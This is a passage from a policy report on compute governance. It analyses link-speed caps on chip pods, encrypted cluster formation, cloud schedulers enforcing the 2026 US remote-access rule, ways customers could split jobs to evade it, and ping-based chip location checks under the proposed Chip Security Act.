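| One synchronization | 0.55 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Synchronizing after every step | Training takes 11% longer | Training takes 29 times as long |
| Synchronizing after every 100 steps | 0.1% longer | 28% longer |

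These are minimum delays, because averaging among many pods can require up to twice as much traffic. Even so, the version with a limit for each chip would have little effect on users. The stricter version would make ordinary training impractical, but its 29-fold slowdown falls short of the 100-fold goal, which would require a cap of about 0.28 GB/s for the pod.

Synchronizing every 100 steps removes most of this slowdown. If waiting were the only loss, the example run would take 115 days instead of 90. A developer could reduce the wait further by sending the update while the pods keep calculating. A hundred steps take 500 seconds and the transfer takes 140, so the chips would never have to stop, but the pods would be working from slightly outdated information.

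A cap can restore the slowdown only if it is much tighter. For training to take 100 times as long when a developer synchronizes every 100 steps, the pod's allowance would have to fall to about 2.8 megabytes per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers already train this way. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from the result. The copies diverge between averaging steps, so the model may learn a little less from each token.

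In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers spread over three continents. The servers synchronized every 100 steps and shortened each number they sent from 32 bits to 8, which cut the traffic 400-fold. The company reported that its chips were busy 83 to 96 percent of the time, so communication took up the other 4 to 17 percent.

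INTELLECT-1 trained on about a trillion tokens, or roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. After two years it is probably no longer the largest run of its kind. A regulator needs to know how much computing efficiency is lost when training a model that takes over a hundred times as much computing. The example run's 16,000 chips would make up 63 pods, and the more copies of the model there are, the further they can drift apart. At that scale, a 30 percent loss would be expensive but affordable for a determined developer, while the proposal would still work if the loss were tenfold.

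*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that fixed sets may bring modest benefits soon, mostly because operators could install slow links quickly, but that those benefits may shrink fast as distributed training improves. Based on the figures above, a 1 GB/s cap for the pod would hinder large training runs without preventing them. It would be useful against a developer in a hurry, who would also have to use less common software. It would not guarantee that chips sold under an exemption can't train a leading model.

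Older rules are also based on the assumption that training requires chips to be close together. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not count as a supercomputer under its controls.

### Four places to enforce the cap

A cap on links has to cover every way out of the pod. A pod of 32 servers like DeepSeek's has 256 network cards, each able to send 50 GB/s. One card outside the cap could carry 50 times the whole pod's allowance.

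| Place | Traffic it could limit | How an owner might get around it | Can it be retrofitted? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Everything that leaves the chip | Defeat the chip's circuits or its signed firmware | Only through firmware | Chip designer |
| Network card | Traffic between servers | Swap the card or add another | Yes | Card maker, or an operator that builds its own |
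| Rack switch | Traffic that leaves the rack | Run a cable around it | Yes | Switch maker and operator |
| Data-center switch | Traffic between pods | Change a setting or run a cable | Yes, within days | Operator |

The chip is the strongest place to enforce these limits. In the agency's sketch, every device in a set holds a private key in tamper-proof silicon and uses it to prove its identity to the others. A chip could then exchange data at full speed only with devices in its set. The H800's limit was simpler because it slowed all NVLink traffic alike and didn't have to identify devices. Ansari found that no enforced fixed-set limit exists yet.

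A network card is easier for both the regulator and the owner to replace. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through it, but that is no problem if every NVLink cable stays inside the pod, as in a 72-chip rack. The card would need FlexHEG's sealed enclosure to keep an owner from adding a second card.

An ordinary setting on a rack switch could cap the speed of the cables leaving the rack, but the owner could buy a different switch. The Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter that its chip controls were not meant to cover telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches, so a buyer whose chips came with a slow switch could order a fast one without a licence under those rules.

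An inspector at the data-center switches would have only 63 pods' connections to watch in the example run, instead of 16,000 network cards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists the tools: in-person audits, cameras, cable inspections, enclosures that prevent rewiring after a visit, and logs that show how the chips are connected. Enforcing the cap at the switches is the quickest option for a data center that has agreed to inspections, but it gives no protection once the chips leave the building. An export exemption therefore needs the cap in the chip or in a sealed product, since the buyer owns everything else.

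### Encrypted cluster formation

Encryption offers another way to fix the members of a set, without slowing any link. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for FlexHEG devices, in which the guarantee processor beside each AI chip controls the keys:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using each device's unique identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the list and picks out the devices that it will send to.
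3. It asks an outside authority for permission to do so. The authority replies with a signed approval, which can include a speed or time limit, and the public keys of those devices. In a version without an authority, the processor looks up the keys in a stored table.
4. It creates a random session key and uses it to encrypt everything that its chip sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key, so that only those recipients can read it, and sends it to them.
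6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that it has approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipient loads the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and the calculation starts.

A chip outside the list would receive only scrambled data. If the authority refuses to approve lists of more than 256 devices, it uses keys to create a fixed set, and it can change the maximum later. It also learns the size of each cluster before the work begins. That would help auditors because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, a reported training total is complete only if the auditor knows which chips took part.

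Each device uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A pod of 256 devices needs 256 session keys, while a separate key for each pair would require more than 32,000. But someone who breaks into one device gets the keys of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of their past traffic with their private keys, which the intruder would not have. Some network switches also add up numbers from several chips as the data passes through. They would have to decrypt the data first, so they would need trusted processors and protection of their own.

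The chip's manufacturer would usually maintain the stored table in step 3, and Nvidia already provides something similar for checking attestations offline. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the production of the devices publish its own table, so that anyone can compare the tables.

Encryption can't fully close the pod, because answers to users and saved copies of a model have to leave in a form that someone outside can read, and a developer could hide gradients among them. Traffic outside the approved list would still need a speed cap. The approval step allows for one, but the devices would have to measure the traffic themselves.

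### Inference inside a pod

The cap matters much less for serving users if the model fits in one pod. A pod of 256 H100s has enough memory, about 20 terabytes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs V3 on H800s, with groups of 32 chips to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. One group of each takes 176 chips, which fits comfortably in a 256-chip pod.

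Smaller pods could slow the model's output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a limit of around a hundred chips might be enough to restrict training. DeepSeek's groups of 144 would then be split between two pods and depend on the slower links between them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates the delay at 50 GB/s. For each layer of the model, a chip handling 32 tokens exchanges about 6 megabytes with the chips that hold the experts, which takes 121 microseconds. The paper allows the same time again for computation, so the 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to at most 67 tokens per second. At 1 GB/s per chip, the exchange would take 50 times as long, and each user would get one or two tokens per second. DeepSeek could probably rearrange the model to need fewer chips, with some loss of efficiency.

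Text takes up very little of the 1 GB/s allowance. Each of DeepSeek's H800s can take in up to 9,213 tokens per second when it processes prompts. At four bytes per token, a pod of 256 doing nothing else would receive 9.4 megabytes per second, less than 1 percent of the allowance. But that is more than the cap of 2.8 megabytes per second that would defeat synchronization every 100 steps. Capping only outgoing traffic would help, because answers are usually shorter than prompts. Images and video would need far more bandwidth in either direction.

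Part of building a model also looks like inference. Developers improve reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and then training on the results, and generating the attempts is often the bottleneck. A fixed set would barely slow this step, because pods can generate attempts separately. Each pod sends back text and occasionally needs a fresh copy of the model. Sending a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 seconds at 1 GB/s.

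### Scientific computing

The chips running a large simulation cannot synchronize less often. In a weather model, for example, each chip calculates one block of the atmosphere and needs the latest values from the edges of the neighboring blocks before it can take the next step.

Suppose each chip in a simulation handles a cube of 500 × 500 × 500 cells, with 80 bytes of data per cell, and takes a tenth of a second per step. One face of the cube is 20 megabytes. A pod of 256 chips, arranged as a box of 8 × 8 × 4 cubes, has 256 outer faces, so it must send its neighbors about 5.1 GB per step. If the whole pod were limited to 1 GB/s, each step would take about 50 times as long. Under the same cap, a training run that synchronizes every 100 steps would take 28 percent longer. If the limit were 1 GB/s per chip, the busiest chips, at the corners of the box, would need 0.06 seconds to send their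 three outer faces, so the simulation would take up to 60 percent longer.

Many simulations fit in one pod and would run at full speed. The cap would do the most harm to larger simulations, which it was never meant to stop. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would block the largest AI training runs but spare scientific computing, and the example suggests that link speed alone may not separate the two. With an adjustable cap, a weather service could apply for a higher limit for a set period through the approval step in encrypted cluster formation, but the authority would have to judge whether the job was really a weather model.

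## Limits enforced by cloud and data-center operators

A cloud company already decides, job by job, how many chips each customer gets. It can give a weather service 10,000 chips and limit another customer to 500 without changing any hardware. Governments have begun to use this ability. The main example is a US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, on data centers that supply computing to Chinese companies.

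### The remote-access rule

Until then, renting was a legal way around the export limits. The law firm Wiley traces this to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS repeated this opinion in 2014. A data center in Malaysia needed a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai, but not to let an engineer there use one remotely. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

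The rule applies to the hardware because renting out computing power is still not an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips or servers needs a licence if they know that the equipment will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

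"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the score that BIS also uses for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the threshold. Fewer than 380 newer chips would exceed it if each were more than twice as fast. The 16,000 H100s in the example run have 21 times the threshold TPP.

Whether an operator exceeds the threshold can depend on whether it adds up all its Chinese customers or counts each one separately. Morrison Foerster refers to computing for "companies", while Wiley's summary refers to computing for "an entity". Ten Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be far over the threshold together, though each would be well under it. The word "aggregate" in the rule could refer to customers or only to chips, so a cautious operator would add up the chips used by all its Chinese customers.

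The trigger also requires knowledge, which US export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so a supplier can't protect itself by never asking who the customers are.

Suppose a data-center company in Norway buys 4,000 H100s for European customers. The exporter knows of no Chinese customers, so this part of the rule requires no licence. A year later the company rents 1,000 of the chips, with a combined 15.8 million TPP, to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers such a change of use, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. The Norwegian company would need a licence before signing the contract.

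The threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies exceed it, but would not if they were separate. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the computing for these customers apart from the rest. An operator could also stay within the rule by serving Chinese customers from ten unlinked sites with 750 H100s each.

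Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". For some of them, this replaces a milder policy from May 2026, when BIS let "bona fide" operators, a term it did not define, keep using until further notice the chips they held (Holland & Knight, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so the rule's terms may end up in court.

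A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that this part exempts companies with US headquarters if they submit monthly reports. The rule also exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies run.

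### How a scheduler applies the limit

An operator that wants to stay under the threshold has to build the limit into the software that hands out machines. Suppose the Norwegian company has 500 servers with eight H100s each. Chinese-owned customers already rent 90 of them, or 11.4 million TPP, and another such customer asks for ten more. The control plane would go through these steps:

1. It checks the customer's login and looks up the company behind the account, its ultimate parent and the parent's headquarters. The operator's staff recorded these when the customer signed up.
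2. It consults a quota ledger, a table with the limit for each group of customers and the amount in use. Ten more servers would bring the group to 12.7 million TPP.
3. It admits four servers, which bring the group to 11.9 million, and refuses the other six or puts them in a queue. It has to check the ledger and reserve the machines in a single operation, because otherwise two requests that arrived together could both claim the same space.
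4. It places the job on four free servers and opens the network connections among them.
5. It records when each server starts and stops.
6. When the customer's time runs out, it sends a warning so that the program can save its work. It then shuts the servers down and returns their TPP to the ledger.

The operator also has to repeat the ownership lookup from time to time. If a Chinese company bought one of the European customers during a job, the group could go over the limit without anyone starting a new server.

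A TPP threshold limits how much computing customers can use at once, but not the total they use over time. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in AI arithmetic. A customer with 94 servers, one short of the threshold, could use that many chip-hours in about five months.

To enforce a cap on the total, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator would instead add up chip-hours in the ledger and choose a rate for converting them to FLOP. At peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours, which 16,000 chips use up in a little over seven days. The example run averages 35 percent of peak, so it reaches the threshold after 21 days. An operator who assumes peak speed would stop the run two weeks early, at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator who assumes 35 percent could let a more efficient developer go well past the limit.

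Much of the technology for these limits already exists. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters, lets an administrator cap both the number of chips an account uses at once and the total chip-minutes it uses. With one setting, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers the whole job. Without that setting, Slurm starts the job anyway and kills it when the allowance runs out.

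### Nitro and the separate control plane

These limits fail if customers can access the software that enforces them. On a traditional cloud server, the operator's management programs run on the same CPU as the customers' virtual machines. A customer who broke out of a virtual machine could tamper with the meter or ignore an order to stop.

Amazon's Nitro design, introduced in 2017, moves most of that work to separate hardware. Cards with their own processors handle the server's network traffic and storage. One of them, the Nitro controller, receives commands from Amazon's control plane to start or stop virtual machines. A security chip on the main board keeps the CPU from rewriting the server's firmware. Only a thin layer of Amazon's software remains on the CPU, to divide it among customers, and a customer who rents the whole machine can run without that layer.

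A customer who rents a server from Amazon can replace the operating system and the driver but can't get into the server's Nitro cards. A network speed cap on a Nitro card would keep working after a change of driver, and if the card stopped forwarding traffic, the customer would lose contact with the machine. The customer also can't remove the card, because the server is in Amazon's building. The mining limiter on graphics cards failed partly because the cards' owners controlled the computers around them.

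Amazon writes and signs the software on its Nitro cards and runs the control plane that sends them commands. It says that none of its employees can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. That promise covers customers' data, but Amazon could still raise a quota or leave a customer out of the ledger with an ordinary administrative change.

A large public company has a lot to lose by failing to enforce limits, but a small operator may be more willing to take the risk. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 1,000 H100s pays $17.5 million a year, which gives the operator a strong reason not to check closely who owns that customer. In the Malaysian smuggling case, the front company ran the servers itself, so a limit in its scheduler would have had no effect. To check an operator like that, a regulator needs evidence that the operator doesn't produce, such as power readings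 or a site inspection.

### One customer, several accounts

Honest operators face a different problem because a customer can split one job among several of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or 256 servers. A Chinese company might want 256 servers of H100s, totalling 32.4 million TPP, without its providers applying for a licence.

| How the company splits the job | What one operator's ledger shows | What would reveal the whole job |
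|---|---|---|
| Four subsidiaries with 64 servers each, at one provider | 8.1 million TPP per account | A ledger organized by ultimate parent |
| Four shell companies with no recorded owner in common | Four unrelated customers | Shared payment details, or heavy traffic among the accounts |
| A reseller that rents all 256 servers | One customer, perhaps from Singapore | A contract that makes the reseller name its users |
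| Three providers, with at most 86 servers at each | At most 10.9 million TPP | A ledger that covers all three providers |

Cloud companies design their quotas mostly to share out scarce machines and protect customers from surprise bills. Amazon, for example, sets them separately for each account and region. Applying the remote-access threshold separately to each account and region would miss the four subsidiaries. Organizing the ledger by parent company fixes this and requires a modest change to a database.

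Shell companies are harder to detect because someone has to investigate them. But the servers in a large training run exchange data constantly, so if four supposedly unrelated customers send each other gigabytes every second, the operator can see this in its network records and ask why. Ignoring that traffic could count as avoiding the facts.

If a company splits its computing among three providers, every provider's ledger can be correct while the company uses 2.7 times the threshold in total. It is unclear whether the three sites would count as linked data centers. The company has joined them into one system, but each operator sees only encrypted traffic to an outside address and may not have the knowledge the rule requires.

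The slower connection between providers wouldn't prevent evasion of the rule either, because the three groups of servers, like separate pods, could train while exchanging data infrequently. For a model with 70 billion parameters, sending 140 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second line after every 500 seconds of work would add about 11 seconds, or 2 percent.

To fix this, every provider would report the parent company, the number of chips and the hours to one authority, which would add them up. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence wouldn't do this, because it doesn't list the customers who rent the machines. The monthly reports in the November rule cover chips going to US companies in the five listed countries.

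### From reporting to chip licences

The United States came closer to such a record on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s working on 8-bit numbers. Neither requirement would have applied to the example run.

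The order also directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of those customers trained a very large model. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues used the order as their case study in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed four roles for cloud companies: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They argued that cloud companies can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. The amount of computing is on the customer's bill, but Rahman and Tajdari's later tests suggest that training is harder to tell from inference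 when a customer disguises the work.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put controls on some trained models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a cloud provider could be guilty of aiding a violation if a customer exported a model without permission. In doubtful cases, the provider was to ask about the customer's plans. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the controls on models.

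Customer checks returned as a condition of sale in January 2026, when BIS began to consider exports of some advanced chips to China case by case. Under a notice in the Federal Register (2026), an applicant must show, among other things, that the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

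The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The act would give the government clearer authority over rented computing. The November rule covered much of the same activity without needing a Senate vote, but an agency can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

A licence requirement aimed at customers from certain countries replaced a duty to report large training runs, including those by American developers. The present rule does not require an operator to report a 16,000-chip run by a company from California or France.

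### Speed, cost and privacy

BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Operators with existing customers got 90 days. Chips with new circuits would take years to replace older ones. A limit in a scheduler also covers every chip the operator owns, whatever its age or brand, and a government can lower the threshold just by publishing a new number.

Companies and banks reacted before most operators had changed any software. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Data-center companies with Chinese customers were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had reportedly put loans for such projects on hold. These accounts are second-hand. The stopped shipments probably have more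 to do with the licences for those countries than with the limit on renting, but the attempted sales and frozen loans suggest that operators and lenders take the limit seriously.

The check takes almost no computing time because the control plane makes it before the job starts, and it doesn't slow the chips as encryption or a link cap would. The operator does have to pay staff to trace who owns its customers, and it loses revenue on machines it is not allowed to rent out. If the six refused servers in Norway stood empty, the operator would lose about $2,300 a day at $2 per chip-hour. A customer whose ownership is recorded incorrectly may wait days for a person to correct the record.

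Privacy is a smaller problem with this ledger than with most ways of monitoring chips, since it needs only a company's name, its owner, the number of chips and the hours. These records are still sensitive, because a rival that saw a developer go from 2,000 chips to 20,000 could guess that it had started on a new model. Providers that share a ledger should therefore send their entries to a regulator and not see one another's. Replacing company names with codes would add little protection, because so few companies rent chips by the thousand that an insider could often guess which company each code stood for.

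To apply the exemption for recommendation systems, the operator also has to find out what the customer's program does, because a shopping company's recommendation system and a language model can run on the same servers, one after the other. The operator can either accept the customer's word or classify the work from power and memory readings, which produces some errors. Confidential computing would leave the operator with even less information.

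### Companies that own their machines

These limits depend on the operator being separate from the customer. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, where its own engineers ran the scheduler. The company can change a quota in that scheduler whenever it likes, and it would be running the customer check on itself.

US export rules cover part of this gap, because a chip shipped to a Chinese-owned company needs a licence wherever the company builds. Holland & Knight notes that this requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule and that BIS never stopped enforcing it. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. The likely reason is that a chip sold within the country is never exported, and US export law uses "in-country transfer" only for a change of user or use within a foreign country.

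Limits enforced by operators won't apply in practice to chips already in China, because the operators there have no reason to enforce an American limit. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment, that would be 1.0 to 1.25 million H100s, or more than 60 clusters the size of the example run. They base the estimate on their own data, some of it from private sources, so outsiders can't fully check it. The trade statistics they publish to support it also include ordinary servers. But even a tenth of the estimated amount would be enough for six such clusters.

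A scheduler can still produce useful evidence for an owner who wants to prove compliance. The owner could run it in a trusted execution environment, so that its ledger is signed. As with any attestation, though, the ledger would omit servers run under another scheduler, so an auditor would first need a list of the owner's chips and a way to tell where they are.

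## Tracking the chip or inspecting the site: the US Chip Security Act

Once an AI chip leaves the United States, officials have no reliable way to learn where it ends up. Restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, partly through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to provide some way of checking where their chips are.

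### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a version of the bill in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-center chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo.

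Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the text lists these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or from another body that Commerce trusts
- ping-based location checks, in which a trusted server at a known place times the chip's reply
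- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

The text calls the statements "attestations", but people make them, so they are not the signed reports that a chip produces in remote attestation.

Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. An American cloud company might only have to certify the inventory of its own data center in Norway, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept pings. The text does not cover chips inside the United States, ordinary processors or network switches. The requirement applies to chips already abroad only when someone re-exports or transfers them. However, another clause lets Commerce check where exported chips are and record each one's location and user. Auditors of a scheduler or an attestation would need that list.

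If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement based on that review | 2 more years | December 2030 |

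Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these periods are far too long. The periods are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. It could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and met two further conditions.

Under one clause, the bill does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device from working outside a set area). Nor does it direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The clause doesn't clearly forbid Commerce to require a kill switch under its other powers, and manufacturers would remain free to add one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), which campaigns for the bill,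 describes the clause as an explicit ban, but the wording is weaker than that.

The central requirement has also loosened. A draft that Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required reliable verification of diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". In the June text, the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress.

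The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 5, 2026. The House had passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defense legislation, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

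Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills on December 3. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and leaders expected to release the combined text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the package seems likely to pass, but its final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

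### How a ping limits the distance

The most technical option in the bill relies on the fact that a signal needs time to travel. A check would go through these steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip combines the number with a secret key that never leaves it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the reply came from that particular chip.
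4. It converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and every router adds a delay.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, across the strait from a landmark in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is just under 2,000 km from Singapore.

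| Round trip | Greatest distance in fibre | What the landmark can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Johor or in southern China |

The owner of a chip in Johor could make it appear farther away by delaying its replies, but the owner of a chip in Hainan couldn't make it answer in 10 milliseconds. This suits export enforcement, where the regulator mostly needs to know that a chip is not in China. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a researcher named Grunewald explains that a quick reply lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that its owner delayed the reply, so a rule would have to require the owner to explain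 it.

If the chip had no key, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer every ping within 2 milliseconds while the chips worked in Shenzhen. If only the chip can produce the right answer, the computer has to send the random number about 2,600 km to Shenzhen and wait for the result, which adds at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler who extracted the key could load it into the computer in Johor, but would have to do this for every chip.

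Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than light in fibre, so the 200 km figure is not a physical limit. A cautious verifier would use 300 km per millisecond, which places a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 1,500 km. For Johor, that is still enough to exclude China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that a private line over unused ("dark") fibre can be faster than expected because it avoids congestion. A system that estimates distance from typical internet delays would therefore underestimate how far away the chip is, but one that uses the speed of light as its limit would not.

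Short distances are harder. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so even at the speed of light in fibre the whole exchange would have to take less than 1.4 milliseconds. Each millisecond the chip spends calculating its answer adds 100 km to the possible distance. If the chip and the landmark agreed on a temporary key beforehand, the timed answer would need only a very quick calculation, but the landmark would still have to be in or near the same data center.

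GPS is far more precise, to within about 3 meters in good conditions, but IAPS reports that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake its signals. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, data center walls also often block GPS signals. Mobile-phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can locate a device to within 50 to 500 meters, but IAPS considers the underlying protocols insecure, and the chip would normally need an antenna.

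### What it would cost and who should run it

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rated a central ping system best, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. CSET found pings more robust than other ways of locating a chip, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video. Pings are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better.

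In 2024, IAPS expected a software-only system to cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That seems plausible for the machines alone, since fifty rented landmark servers at $300 a month each would cost $180,000 a year. CSET is less optimistic, describing the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

The staff needed to follow up on missed pings would cost more. Suppose a million exported chips answer pings every week, and 1 percent miss a week because of repairs or network faults. That is 10,000 chips, or 1,250 eight-chip servers if whole servers drop out together. At an hour per server, the calls would take 31 full-time staff and cost about $6 million a year if each person costs $200,000. The bill allows "reasonable time" to repair a mechanism before reporting a failure, which would reduce the number of calls but also give a smuggler more time before the failure is reported.

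The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the Chip Security Act's cost to companies to stay below the threshold at which it must warn Congress about a burden on the private sector. That threshold is a little over $200 million a year, so a cost well below it could still be "non-trivial", as CSET calls the cost.

Regular inspections would probably cost more than following up missed pings. Sending two inspectors to 300 foreign sites four times a year, at $15,000 a visit, would cost $18 million a year. Inspections therefore make more sense as a response to suspicious pings than as the first check on every site.

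CSET also concluded that location checks have significant shortcomings that the debate has paid too little attention to. It expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, which is a more modest goal than stopping it. A smuggled chip that never goes online can't respond to a location check, so the missing response is the only sign of a problem. Once the chip is in China, an investigator can usually only refuse the buyer's next order, and the bill provides no way to switch the chip off.

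CSET would let companies choose their own method for the first years, and would allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to mandate one only after the results had been tested. Huizenga's text leaves room for this sequence. CSET is firmer that a single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each new owner had to report instead, a chip could drop off the list every time it was sold.

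CSET would also have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, it would be looking for violations by its own customers and could lose sales for each one it found. A foreign owner might still see a body certified by BIS as an arm of the US government. So, almost certainly, would China, which questioned Nvidia about tracking features in the H20.

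### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill, so his word alone is fairly weak evidence.

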